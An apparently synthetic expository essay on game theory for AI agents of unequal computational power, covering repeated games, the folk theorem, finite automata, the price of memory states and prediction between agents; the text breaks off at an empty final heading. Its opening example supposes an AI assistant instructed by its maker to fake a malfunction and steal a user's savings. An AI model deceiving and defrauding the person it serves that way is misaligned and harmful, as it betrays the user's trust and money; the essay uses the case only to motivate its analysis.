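# Cooperation between AI agents of very unequal computational power

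## Repeated games and strategies written as machines

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its standard models assume that both players can carry out any plan, however complex, and that neither can run the other's program to see what it will do. These assumptions may not hold for AI agents, since one agent may have far more memory or computing time than the other, or may have a copy of the other's program. The theory of cooperation under such inequality draws on work from the 1980s about repeated games between simple machines, and on more recent work about programs that can read or run one another.

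*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. She considers handing it to an AI assistant made by a company, Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, the money earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so each side forgoes $25,000. Bobble then gives Alice part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, she can now hire a programmer to run it in a closed test environment and learn what it will do with her savings. The assistant cannot simulate Alice in return. Access to the code may not be enough to make the deal work, because Alice would rather save the $7,000 and trust Bobble blindly, and Bobble may instruct the assistant to steal in the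 hope that she does.

Here Alice is the simulator, the agent that can run or analyse the other's program before acting, and the assistant is the simulated agent. More generally, the stronger agent is the one with more computational power, which can mean more memory, more time or more access to the other's program. The question is which cooperative arrangements between two such agents are stable, and which agent sets their terms.

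### One round and many

The usual model of cooperation under temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row agent's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings an agent 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Because defecting is better either way, two agents who meet once and reason correctly both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own alone. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves both better off, but neither agent can bring it about by itself.

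Suppose the same two agents play round after round, each seeing what the other did, and neither knows of a last round. Each cares about its long-run average payoff, which is the total over the first T rounds divided by T, as T grows without limit. Both follow a strategy of permanent punishment, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. If neither defects, each gets 3 in every round. An agent that defects first gets 4 once and at most 1 in each later round. Compared with continued cooperation, it is one point ahead after the round in which it defects, but at least 2T − 3 points behind after T rounds, counting from that round, for any T of 2 or more. Its long-run average falls from 3 to at most 1.

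An agent need not be infinitely patient for this to work. If it values a payoff one round away at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), and a defection followed by punishment is worth at most 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever δ ≥ 1/3.

A punishment can lower an agent's average payoff only to its security level, the lowest average the other agent can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this level is 1, because an agent that always defects never gets less than 1, and a partner that always defects never lets it get more. By the folk theorem, the central result about repeated games, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each agent more than its security level can result from an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. A pair is feasible if the agents can reach it as an average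 over the four cells of the table.

The folk theorem permits a wide range of outcomes. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that, with the payoffs above, the permitted region is a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (3⅔, 1) and (1, 3⅔). The agents reach the third of these corners by repeating a three-round cycle in which the first defects and the second cooperates for two rounds, and then both cooperate for one. The first agent averages (4 + 4 + 3)/3 = 3⅔ and the second (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1, which is no more than the second could get by always defecting. Any arrangement slightly better for the second agent than this is an equilibrium, just as equal cooperation is. The folk theorem therefore establishes that cooperation is possible but does not determine who gets most of the gain, which is where one would expect an advantage in computational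 power to matter.

The proof generalises the argument from permanent punishment. The agents follow a sequence of outcomes with the right average payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds it to its security level forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe this classical version and note that punishing forever may hurt the punisher too, which would make the threat hard to believe. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, had already solved this problem for agents that do not discount the future. In their versions, a punishment lasts only long enough to wipe out the gain from departing, and an agent that fails to punish is punished itself. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that credible punishments also suffice in every two-player game with discounting, if the agents are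 patient enough. The problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round, so an agent that stopped punishing while the other still defected would only lose.

### Automata

The folk theorem puts no limit on how complicated a strategy may be, but no real agent chooses from the full set of possible strategies. A pure strategy is a fixed plan that specifies an action for every possible history of play. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, writing down the number of pure strategies for a prisoner's dilemma repeated a hundred times would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

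Aumann (1981), in *Survey of repeated games*, mentioned two ways to model a player with limited powers. The player can remember only a fixed number of past rounds, or it can play through a finite automaton, the simplest theoretical model of a computer. Jacob Marschak and C. B. McGuire had already proposed automata for economics in unpublished notes, but game theorists, including Neyman and Elchanan Ben-Porath, built a theory on the idea only after Aumann's survey. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, saw something artificial in describing a decision maker as a machine, but did so because he had no better-established tool. The description is less artificial for software agents.

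An automaton consists of

1. a finite set of states;
2. a starting state, q₁;
3. an action rule f, which gives an action f(q) for each state q;
4. a transition rule g, which gives the next state g(q, a) for each state q and each action a of the other agent.

In the first round the automaton plays f(q₁). If the other agent plays a₁, the automaton moves to the state q₂ = g(q₁, a₁), plays f(q₂) in the second round, and so on. The size of an automaton is its number of states. It serves as the measure of memory, because the current state is all that an automaton retains of the past. Three strategies for the prisoner's dilemma look like this:

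| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 (start) | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | defect | 1 | 2 |
| Permanent punishment | 1 (start) | cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | defect | 2 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other agent's last action. It differs from permanent punishment in only one transition, which determines whether it forgives a partner who returns to cooperation. Counting rounds takes more states, so a strategy that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives needs at least four, as Rubinstein notes. No finite automaton can cooperate once, defect once, cooperate once, defect twice, cooperate once, defect three times, and so on without end, because the count it would have to keep eventually exceeds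 any fixed number of states.

When always-defect plays tit-for-tat, both automata start in state 1, and in round one always-defect gets 4 and tit-for-tat gets 0. Tit-for-tat then moves to state 2 and stays there, because always-defect has only one state and never stops defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1 in every round from the second onward. Their long-run averages are both 1, since the first round's payoffs don't affect the limit. The cycle is longer if tit-for-tat plays a copy of itself that starts in state 2. In round one the original cooperates and the copy defects. Each then repeats the other's last move, so they swap moves every round. Each player's payoff alternates between 0 and 4, for an average of 2, whereas two ordinary copies of tit-for-tat would average 3 each.

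Play between two automata always ends in a cycle, which Neyman proves in a few lines. The current pair of states determines all later play. If one automaton has m₁ states and the other m₂, there are m₁ × m₂ such pairs, so some pair must recur within m₁ × m₂ + 1 rounds, and play repeats from then on. For automata with 10 and 1,000 states, the cycle is at most 10,000 rounds long. The long-run average payoff therefore always exists and equals the average over the cycle, whereas with arbitrary strategies it may not exist.

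Restricting agents to automata does not by itself shrink the set of possible agreements. Rubinstein points out that automata can sustain every pattern of outcomes that gives both agents more than their security levels, even against a deviating agent whose strategy no automaton could carry out. The lopsided arrangement above needs only four states on each side, three to keep track of the place in the pattern and one to defect for ever. The results change when the number of states is limited or when each state carries a penalty.

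### Matching pennies and the value of being unpredictable

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gets at least 1, even if its partner knows it will defect. In some other games, a predictable agent can't protect itself this way. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 to it if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by showing the other side. An agent can instead use a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among pure ones. If it tosses a fair coin, it gets 0 on average whatever the other does.

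Suppose the second agent wants to keep the first one's payoff as low as possible. If the first agent can foresee which side the second will show, it matches that side and gets 1. If the second agent tosses the coin instead, it holds the first agent to 0. Fudenberg and Maskin make the general point that security levels are often lower when the punisher may use mixed strategies. But if the second agent can foresee the first one's choice, it can hold the first agent to −1. An agent whose partner can predict it therefore has a lower security level than it would have among equals, and by the logic of the folk theorem, a lower security level makes agreements that are worse for that agent sustainable. Neyman studies games of pure conflict like this one because they determine how severe a punishment can be in games where the agents can also gain by cooperating. How much harm superior prediction does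 depends on the game. In matching pennies it lowers the first agent's security level by one point per round, while in the prisoner's dilemma the security level stays at 1.

The automata defined above are deterministic. Hernández and Solan define a mixed automaton as a probability distribution over such automata. The agent draws one before play begins and uses it throughout. Its behaviour is unpredictable only while the other agent does not know which automaton it drew, and a long game gives the other agent many rounds to find out.

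### Leaders and followers

Being predictable can also be an advantage. A commitment is a choice that an agent can no longer change and that the other agent can know about before acting. The agent that commits first is the leader, and the other, the follower, responds as well as it can. Economists call these Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed them in 1934. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) also call them leadership games in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. The 2005 Nobel *Award ceremony speech* for Aumann and Thomas Schelling credited Schelling with being the first to demonstrate the strategic importance of commitment.

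Kovařík and colleagues give an example with two actions on each side (the row agent's payoff is again first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When both agents choose at once, the column agent does better with Left whatever the row agent does (3 instead of 2 against Up, 1 instead of 0 against Down). The row agent can work this out, so it plays Down and gets 2, while the column agent gets 1. If the column agent instead commits to Right before the row agent moves, the row agent gets 0 from Down and 1 from Up, so it plays Up. The column agent, as leader, then gets 2 instead of 1. The row agent, as follower, gets 1 instead of 2, even though it knows the column agent's move before choosing its own.

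A program that another agent can run beforehand can act as a commitment of this sort, provided its owner cannot alter it afterwards. The simulated agent, the weaker one in terms of access, is then the leader. Its gain depends on what it can commit to. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, committing to cooperate gains the leader nothing, because the follower's best response is to defect, which leaves the leader with a payoff of 0. In the repeated game, the leader can commit to a whole automaton. If it commits to punishing any defection permanently, the follower can do no better than cooperate in every round, and both average 3.

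## What it means for one agent to have more computational power

Permanent punishment requires only two states, so even an agent with very little memory can commit to it. Other tasks require more memory or different resources. One agent may have more states than another, more computing time per move, or a better source of randomness, and it may remember more past rounds or hold a copy of the other's program. An agent can have some of these advantages without the others.

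### States, recall, time, randomness and access

Kalai and Stanford (1988) observe in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* that the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out a strategy equals the number of different strategies that strategy can turn into after the various possible histories. Permanent punishment, for instance, needs two states, because it continues either as permanent punishment or as always-defect.

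Recall is the number of past rounds an agent can remember. A strategy that repeats the other agent's action from ten rounds ago needs a recall of only ten rounds, but an automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to play it, one for each possible series of ten actions. A strategy that ignores the other agent's first defection and punishes forever after the second needs only three states, but no fixed recall is enough, because the first defection may have happened earlier than the agent can remember.

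An agent that remembers one more round than another can sometimes predict perfectly what the other can only guess. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes a seller who sets a new price every day and two buyers who learn it only after making a trip that costs 3. One buyer values the service at 6 and can detect patterns in the last three prices. The other values it at 4 and can detect patterns in the last four. The seller repeats a cycle of sixteen prices, each either 5 or 1, in which every series of four prices occurs exactly once. After any three prices, 5 and 1 are equally likely, so the first buyer expects to pay 3 on average and makes the trip every day. The last four prices determine the next one, so the second buyer comes only on days when the price is 1. The seller earns 3½ a day, compared with at most 3 from a constant price. The second buyer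 gains nothing from predicting perfectly, because the trip and the purchase together cost 4, which is what the service is worth to that buyer.

Remembering five rounds would be no better than remembering four here. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, recounts a similar result for repeated games. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that having a longer memory than the opponent gives no strategic advantage. Researchers at the institute have since found conditions under which an agent can remember less than its opponent and still play optimally. These results concern the best reply to a given strategy, not how an agent finds out what that strategy is.

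The automaton model leaves out computing time, so an automaton moves to its next state instantly, however hard the rule is to work out. Rubinstein's 1986 model also ignores the effort of finding a good rule. Hernández and Solan mention a game in which one player names a whole number and the other says whether it is prime, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. With unlimited time, the second player always wins. Fast tests for primality now exist, so finding the factors of a large number would be a better example, but in either version a large memory is little use to an agent with no time to calculate. Chen and Tang, in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, therefore model agents as general-purpose computers and restrict both running time and storage.

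Randomness can make up for a lack of memory. In matching pennies, even an agent with a single state can protect itself by tossing a coin every round, whereas a deterministic automaton with a million states loses every round to an opponent that can run a copy of it.

Access to the other agent's program can also outweigh a large difference in memory. Suppose an automaton in the repeated prisoner's dilemma defects until its partner has played one particular series of 40 actions. It then cooperates for as long as the partner does, and starts again after any mistake. It has 41 states. A partner with a copy of the program can read the series, and needs 41 states to play it and then cooperate. A partner with a million states but no copy sees only defections until it plays the right series, so its own play soon repeats and contains at most a million different series of 40 actions. There are about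 1.1 trillion possible series. If the automaton's owner chose one at random, the larger agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever playing it.

The small agent's success here is an instance of a general lemma from *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988). Against a known automaton with n states, some reply with at most n states does as well as any larger one. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) proves this by drawing the known automaton as a map, where each state is a point and each action available to the replying agent is an arrow to the next point, marked with its payoff. The best long-run reply is to go to the loop with the highest average payoff and stay on it, which takes at most one state for each point along the way. Finding the loop takes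 computing time, but an agent that has found it needs no more memory than its partner.

### Limits and prices

Models of bounded agents either limit complexity or penalize it. With a limit, an agent can use any automaton up to a certain number of states without penalty. With a penalty, it can use as many states as it likes, but each one reduces its payoff. Hernández and Solan give code-breaking as an example of a limit, since countries may be willing to spend almost anything on it but cannot go beyond the available technology. Software on a device with fixed memory also has a limit, while software running on rented computers has a penalty, because more computing costs more money.

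The difference matters for threats. An agent with a limit on its number of states can keep an unused punishment without lowering its payoff, as long as the punishment fits within the limit. If each state reduces the agent's payoff, the agent has a reason to drop any state that play never reaches.

Rubinstein studied the smallest possible price in 1986. Each agent pays a fee in every round for each state it keeps, whether or not it uses the state, but the fee is so small that it only breaks ties. An agent wants the highest average payoff first and, among automata that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. Two agents that both use permanent punishment can then slide into mutual defection as follows:

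1. Both cooperate in every round and average 3. Neither automaton ever enters its punishing state.
2. Agent A switches to always-cooperate, which has one state. Play does not change, so A still gets 3 and saves a state.
3. Agent B now has a partner that never punishes. It switches to always-defect and gets 4 in every round, while A gets 0.
4. A switches to always-defect as well, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Neither agent can now gain by changing its automaton.

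Step 2 alone shows that the original pair is not an equilibrium. For the same reason, neither is tit-for-tat, nor any arrangement whose only threat is a state that otherwise goes unused, including the four-state automata that produce the unequal payoffs of 3⅔ and 1. An automaton can keep a threat only if it can carry it out with states it uses anyway. Rubinstein compares this to people letting go of institutions and abilities that they do not use regularly.

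### What survives a very small price

An arrangement that Rubinstein calls give and take passes this test. Each automaton has two states. In "take" it defects, and it moves to "give" only if the other agent cooperates. In "give" it cooperates, then returns to "take" whatever the other does. If the agents start in different states, each gets 4 one round and 0 the next, for an average of 2. An agent that refuses to give keeps its partner in "take" and gets at most 1 per round from then on. Each agent keeps using both states, so neither can drop one without losing payoff.

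In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein also required that neither agent would want to replace its automaton at any later point in the game, and called this a semi-perfect equilibrium. Lasting mutual cooperation doesn't meet this requirement. Once it has begun, an agent could switch to always-cooperate, which produces the same play with a single state, but its partner would then prefer to defect. The only remaining outcomes are mutual defection and cycles in which one agent cooperates while the other defects, as when they take turns.

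Part of the proof shows why such cycles do not include rounds of mutual cooperation. Suppose that A takes the same action in two successive rounds of a cycle while B changes its action. A then uses two states for these rounds only to keep count. It could merge them and move to its next state when B's action changes, which would save a state without lowering A's payoff. So in equilibrium the agents always change their actions at the same time, and the cycle consists either entirely of rounds in which both take the same action or entirely of rounds in which they take opposite actions.

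Rubinstein and Abreu dropped the requirement about later replacement and let each agent choose its automaton once, at the start. Lasting cooperation is then possible if both agents use their threats before they begin to cooperate. In Rubinstein's example, each automaton starts in a punishing state, "showoff", in which it defects, and it begins to cooperate only after the other agent has defected too. If the other defects later, it returns to "showoff". Two such automata defect once and then cooperate forever, so both average 3. Against this automaton, an agent that always defects gets 1 and 4 in turn, an average of 2½, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Each agent needs its punishing state in the first round but could drop it afterwards, so the pair is not semi-perfect. Whether cooperation survives therefore depends on whether an agent, or its owner, can shrink the automaton during the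 game.

The equilibrium payoffs that Rubinstein and Abreu found for the prisoner's dilemma form a cross, with one arm from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The cross excludes the rest of the folk theorem's quadrilateral, so the better-off agent, which could be either one, can get at most 3 instead of 3⅔.

Even this much depends on counting only states. *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (Banks and Sundaram, 1990) uses a measure of complexity that also reflects how closely a strategy monitors the other agent. Under this measure, an agent that faces the showoff automaton can reduce its complexity by defecting once and then cooperating forever without monitoring its partner. It still has two states and play does not change, but it would no longer respond to a defection, so its partner can defect freely. Banks and Sundaram found that equilibrium play in every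 round is then an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant mutual defection.

In all these models an agent drops a threat without considering how its partner will respond. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen 2010) proposes a "lean equilibrium", in which an agent simplifies its strategy only if neither agent could then gain by deviating. Two agents that both threaten permanent punishment are in a lean equilibrium, because the only simpler strategy with the same payoff is to always cooperate, which would tempt the partner to defect. Which definition is more suitable seems to depend on whether B can read A's program before choosing its own. If it can, A has good reason to keep its threat. If B has already chosen its automaton and cannot see A's, A loses nothing by dropping the threat.

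### Larger prices

Muhammad and Joseph ask how high the price of a state can go before cooperation breaks down. Their agents use deterministic automata, and each gets its average payoff minus λ for every state. With the payoffs used above, two showoff automata give each agent 3 − 2λ, while an agent that switches to always-defect gets 2½ − λ. The pair is therefore an equilibrium as long as λ is at most ½. Agents could also defect for N rounds before they cooperate, which makes the threat more severe but takes N + 1 states. The highest price this can bear is (2N − 1)/(N(N + 1)), which equals ½ for N = 1 and N = 2 and falls after that. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other automata sustain lasting cooperation at a higher price. Their general formulas give four thresholds for this game:

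| Outcome | Highest price per state at which it can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Every payoff pair that automata can sustain when states are free | 0 |
| Lasting mutual cooperation | ½ |
| Anything except mutual defection, if agents may replace their automata during play | between ½ and 1 |
| Anything except mutual defection, if agents choose once | between ½ and 2 |

The first threshold is zero because, at any positive price, an automaton with more than 1 + 3/λ states costs more than it can earn. Only finitely many automata are then worth using, so there are finitely many payoff pairs, whereas free states allow infinitely many. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the last two thresholds are both ½ for payoffs like these. They checked all pairs of automata with up to two states, and some with three, for five sets of payoffs, and found no counterexample. A price of ½ is a quarter of each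 agent's gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so if they are right, only a very high price for memory would rule out cooperation.

Hernández and Solan recover the folk theorem by combining a price of this kind with mixed automata. As the price approaches zero, the agents can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above both security levels, which are calculated with the punisher limited to pure strategies. Both automata begin with k³ rounds of mutual defection, for some large k, so that the threat is part of normal play. They then play a long fixed sequence of joint cooperation and joint defection, and finally settle into a cycle with the intended payoffs. To save memory, they reuse states from the fixed sequence for part of this cycle. Some of these states have to accept either action from the partner, so a partner that knew which ones could deviate without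 being punished.

Each agent therefore picks the reused states at random. A wrong guess by the partner sets off another k³ rounds of punishment, and a thorough search would take on the order of k⁴ states, compared with about k³ for complying. The payoff deducted for each state must be small enough for agents to keep the long punishment and large enough to make the search unprofitable. Hernández and Solan call their automata "outrageously large", since coming within 0.01 of a target payoff takes about a million states.

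Hernández and Solan also separate the power to design a strategy from the power to run one. Rubinstein and Abreu had raised the problem that randomising is itself complex, so a limited agent might prefer to avoid it. Hernández and Solan answer that an owner with ample computing power can draw the automaton at random and give it to a limited agent to run, much as an employer trains a salesperson.

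### Unequal prices

Muhammad and Joseph, like Hernández and Solan, assume the same price for both agents. Their proofs still have implications for unequal prices, because an agent considering a different automaton uses only its own price to compare costs.

Suppose that each state in an automaton reduces the weaker agent's payoff by 0.4 and the stronger agent's by 0.01. Neither gains from an automaton larger than its partner's, so in any equilibrium between deterministic automata the two are the same size. The stronger agent could use forty times as many states for the same total deduction, but it would gain nothing from them. Both can use the showoff automaton and average 3 before deductions. If the weaker agent's deduction rises to 0.6 per state, it gets 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 from the showoff automaton and 2½ − 0.6 = 1.9 from always-defect, so it defects. The larger of the two deductions therefore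 determines whether mutual cooperation is possible, however small the stronger agent's deduction is, as long as it is above zero.

If nothing is deducted from the stronger agent's payoff for its states, cooperation can survive a larger deduction for the weaker agent's. Suppose the stronger agent also defects once and then cooperates, but keeps a third state in which it defects forever after any departure from this pattern. Play never reaches that state, so the stronger agent would drop it if keeping it reduced its payoff even slightly. With a deduction of 0.6 per state, the weaker agent still gets 1.8 from the showoff automaton. Always-defect now sets off the punishment and yields only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and always-cooperate would set it off too. The stronger agent cannot get more than 3 against the showoff automaton. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one until the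 weaker agent's deduction exceeds 2 per state.

With mixed automata, the lower price matters even when it is not zero, because both prices must fall within the range that Hernández and Solan's construction allows. The ratio between the top and bottom of this range grows with k, so large enough automata can accommodate any fixed ratio between the prices. But an agent whose states cost nothing could search for the reused states until it found them, and the construction would fail. Hernández and Solan leave open how much the agents' relative computational power affects the outcome, and suggest that it could be crucial in games of pure conflict.

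Most theorems about unequal agents concern limits, but the lemma about best replies holds for automata of any two sizes. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000), by Neyman and Daijiro Okada, studies games between an agent with a limited number of states and one with no limit. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* includes some games with a known last round in which a suitable limit on one agent is enough to change the result. Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) studies games of pure conflict in which both automata grow but one grows faster, for example as the square or the cube of the other's size. The average payoff approaches that of the single-round game, so in the limit the larger automaton gains nothing from its size. In matching pennies that payoff is 0, and only an exponentially larger automaton could hold the smaller one's average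 payoff below 0.

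## How much more memory an agent needs to predict another

Ben-Porath's theorem relies on a simple way for an agent to hide its next moves. In matching pennies, the owner of an automaton with n states tosses a fair coin n times before play begins and writes the results into the states. The automaton then plays these n results in order, repeatedly, whatever the other agent does. Because the list repeats, an opponent with enough memory could learn it and win every round from then on, but Ben-Porath showed that this takes exponentially more states.

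### Why a moderate advantage is worth nothing

The theorem covers every two-agent game of pure conflict. Let V be the highest average payoff that the weaker agent can secure in a single round by randomising, which is 0 in matching pennies. The weaker agent has n states and the stronger agent has m ≥ n. If (ln m)/n approaches zero as n grows, the weaker agent's average payoff in the repeated game approaches V. The condition holds when m is any polynomial in n, even n¹⁰⁰. For matching pennies, the proof runs as follows.

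1. Suppose the stronger agent is in some particular state when the weaker agent starts a pass through its list. The stronger agent's action in round t of the pass depends only on that state and on the first t − 1 sides of the list. The side in round t comes from a separate coin toss, so the stronger agent predicts it with probability ½, however its automaton works.
2. Let the stronger agent's gain be the number of rounds it wins in the pass minus the number it loses, divided by n. By a standard bound on coin tosses, the probability that this gain is ε or more is at most exp(−ε²n/2).
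3. In later passes the stronger agent has already seen the list, so its state may depend on it. But its current state contains everything it has learnt, and it has only m states. The probability that even one of them would bring a gain of ε or more is at most m·exp(−ε²n/2).
4. If ln m is small enough compared with n, this product is close to zero. Nearly every list is then safe against all m states at once, and the stronger agent gains less than ε in every pass, however long the game lasts.

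In other games, the weaker agent draws each entry of the list from its best mixed strategy, and the constant in the tail bound depends on the payoffs. Ben-Porath also extends the theorem to other measures of complexity that do not differ too much from the number of states.

In matching pennies, the same reasoning limits the stronger agent's expected gain per round to at most √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of states the stronger agent has and n is the number the weaker agent has. An agent with 1,000 states therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.17 per round against one with a million states, and at most 0.24 against one with a trillion. If the stronger agent has n³ states, the limit falls from 0.20 for n = 1,000 to 0.07 for n = 10,000 and 0.009 for n = 1,000,000.

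Very small automata get less protection. Starting from any one state, the stronger agent predicts all n sides on the list with probability 1/2ⁿ, so an agent with m states wins every round of a pass with probability at most m/2ⁿ. For n = 10, this bound is about 10 percent if m is 100 and 98 percent if m is 1,000. For n = 40, even an agent with a million states has less than a one-in-a-million chance of predicting the whole list, and at most about a 9 percent chance of predicting 36 or more of the 40 sides.

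### How many states are enough

If the stronger agent knows the length n of the list of moves that the weaker agent repeats, 2ⁿ states are enough to predict it. With 1,024 states, for example, the stronger agent can always show the opposite of what the weaker agent showed ten rounds ago, and so win every round from the eleventh on against any list of ten moves. The weaker agent could evade this strategy by repeating a list of nine moves, or by using an automaton whose moves depend on the stronger agent's.

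Neyman describes an automaton that also copes with these evasions. Let |A| be the number of actions the weaker agent has. The stronger agent's owner draws a large number of guesses at random and gives each one its own block of n states. A guess consists of a series of n actions and a point in the series to return to. The automaton then plays like this:

1. It plays the best reply to each guessed action for as long as the guess is right.
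2. If the whole series is right, it goes back to the return point and repeats the series from there.
3. As soon as the weaker agent does something else, it moves on to the next guess.

While the stronger agent plays the best reply to every action, the weaker agent's current state alone determines its next state. Because the weaker agent has n states, it must return to an earlier state within n rounds, and from then on it repeats itself. A random guess at its sequence of actions is therefore right with probability at least 1/(n|A|ⁿ), and the stronger agent never has to abandon a right guess. With 5n|A|ⁿ guesses, the stronger agent fails to find a right one in fewer than 1 percent of games. Storing these guesses takes 5n²|A|ⁿ states.

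Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, sets a stronger requirement, that a single automaton win all but finitely many rounds of matching pennies against every opponent with n states. Such an automaton needs at least about 2ⁿ states. To beat an opponent that repeats a pattern of n coin sides forever, it must have a loop of at least n states that fits the pattern. Patterns that differ by more than their starting point need separate loops, and there are about 2ⁿ/n of them. For n = 10 there are exactly 99 such patterns, so the automaton needs at least 990 states.

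Makarov also proves that 2ⁿ multiplied by some polynomial in n is enough. Ben-Porath's earlier automaton was much larger because it worked through every possible opponent in turn, playing optimally against each until the actual opponent's moves ruled it out. Makarov's automaton is designed not to lose any rounds, so it can ignore how the opponent would react to winning one, which greatly reduces the number of possibilities.

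| States for the stronger agent in matching pennies | Weaker agent has 10 states | Weaker agent has 40 states |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for an automaton that beats every opponent | at least 990 | at least 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Neyman's random guesses, failing in under 1% of games | 5.1 × 10⁵ | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Makarov's automaton, never failing | at most 9 × 10⁸ | at most 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Ben-Porath's automaton, never failing | about 10²⁵ | about 10¹⁴³ |

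The gap is much smaller when measured in bits. An automaton with 2ⁿ states has n bits of working memory, just enough to store a list of n binary moves. The weaker agent needs only log₂ n bits to keep its place in the list, because the list itself is part of its fixed program. A list of a million random moves therefore protects the weaker agent well only against opponents with far less than a million bits (125 kilobytes) of working memory, and few software agents have so little.

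### Partial prediction

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, locate the threshold exactly on an exponential scale. If the weaker agent has n states and |I| actions, and the stronger agent has |J| actions, the stronger agent can predict well enough to exploit its opponent fully in any game once it has about min(|I|, |J|)ⁿ states. The stronger agent's own actions matter because it only has to guess which reply to give. With two possible replies, about 2ⁿ states are enough, even against an opponent with ten actions.

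Neyman and Spencer also found that nothing abrupt happens at this point. In matching pennies, an agent with about 1.999ⁿ states already wins nearly every round. Neyman, in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives a formula for smaller advantages, which applies to large n when the weaker agent does not react to its opponent's moves. Let θ be log₂ m divided by n, the stronger agent's working memory in bits for each entry of the list. The stronger agent's moves can then contain at most θ bits of information per round about the weaker agent's. In matching pennies, the share q of rounds that it wins satisfies 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) = θ, which gives these values:

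| Bits of memory per list entry (θ) | Rounds the stronger agent wins | Weaker agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 56% | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 68% | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 89% | −0.78 |
| 1 | 100% | −1 |

A weaker agent that does react may be able to do better than this. Neyman and Spencer left open by how much.

### Recall and the number of rounds

Ehud Lehrer proved a similar theorem in 1988 for agents with limited recall. If the weaker agent remembers n rounds, the stronger agent gains nothing in the long run unless its own recall grows exponentially with n. Neyman's proof again gives the weaker agent a random list, this time much longer than its recall. If no series of n sides occurs twice in the list, the agent can work out its place from the last n sides.

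An agent that remembers 40 rounds can, for example, repeat a random list of 100,000 sides, because the chance that some series of 40 occurs twice is less than half a percent. An opponent that remembers 1,000 rounds can have at most 4¹⁰⁰⁰ different memories, since each round has four possible outcomes. The formula for m states then limits its gain to about 0.17 per round, even though it remembers 25 times as many rounds. Rubinstein's buyer, who remembers four prices, predicts the seller perfectly only because the buyer already knows the seller's cycle.

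Prediction also takes time. Neyman reports that an opponent with unlimited memory can predict an automaton with n states if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds. In matching pennies, a simple argument explains why the length depends on n log n. The opponent keeps a list of all n-state automata that fit the play so far and predicts the move most of them would make next. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the list. The list starts with n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ automata, so the opponent can make at most 79 mistakes against an agent with 10 states and 471 against one with 40. Neyman conjectures that in games much shorter than n log n rounds, even unlimited memory gives no advantage.

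An agent that relies on Neyman's random guesses takes much longer. A wrong guess lasts about two rounds on average, so the agent may need some 20,000 rounds against an automaton with 10 states and some 90 trillion against one with 40. How quickly an agent with limited computing time can learn an automaton is a separate question.

### What prediction does to cooperation

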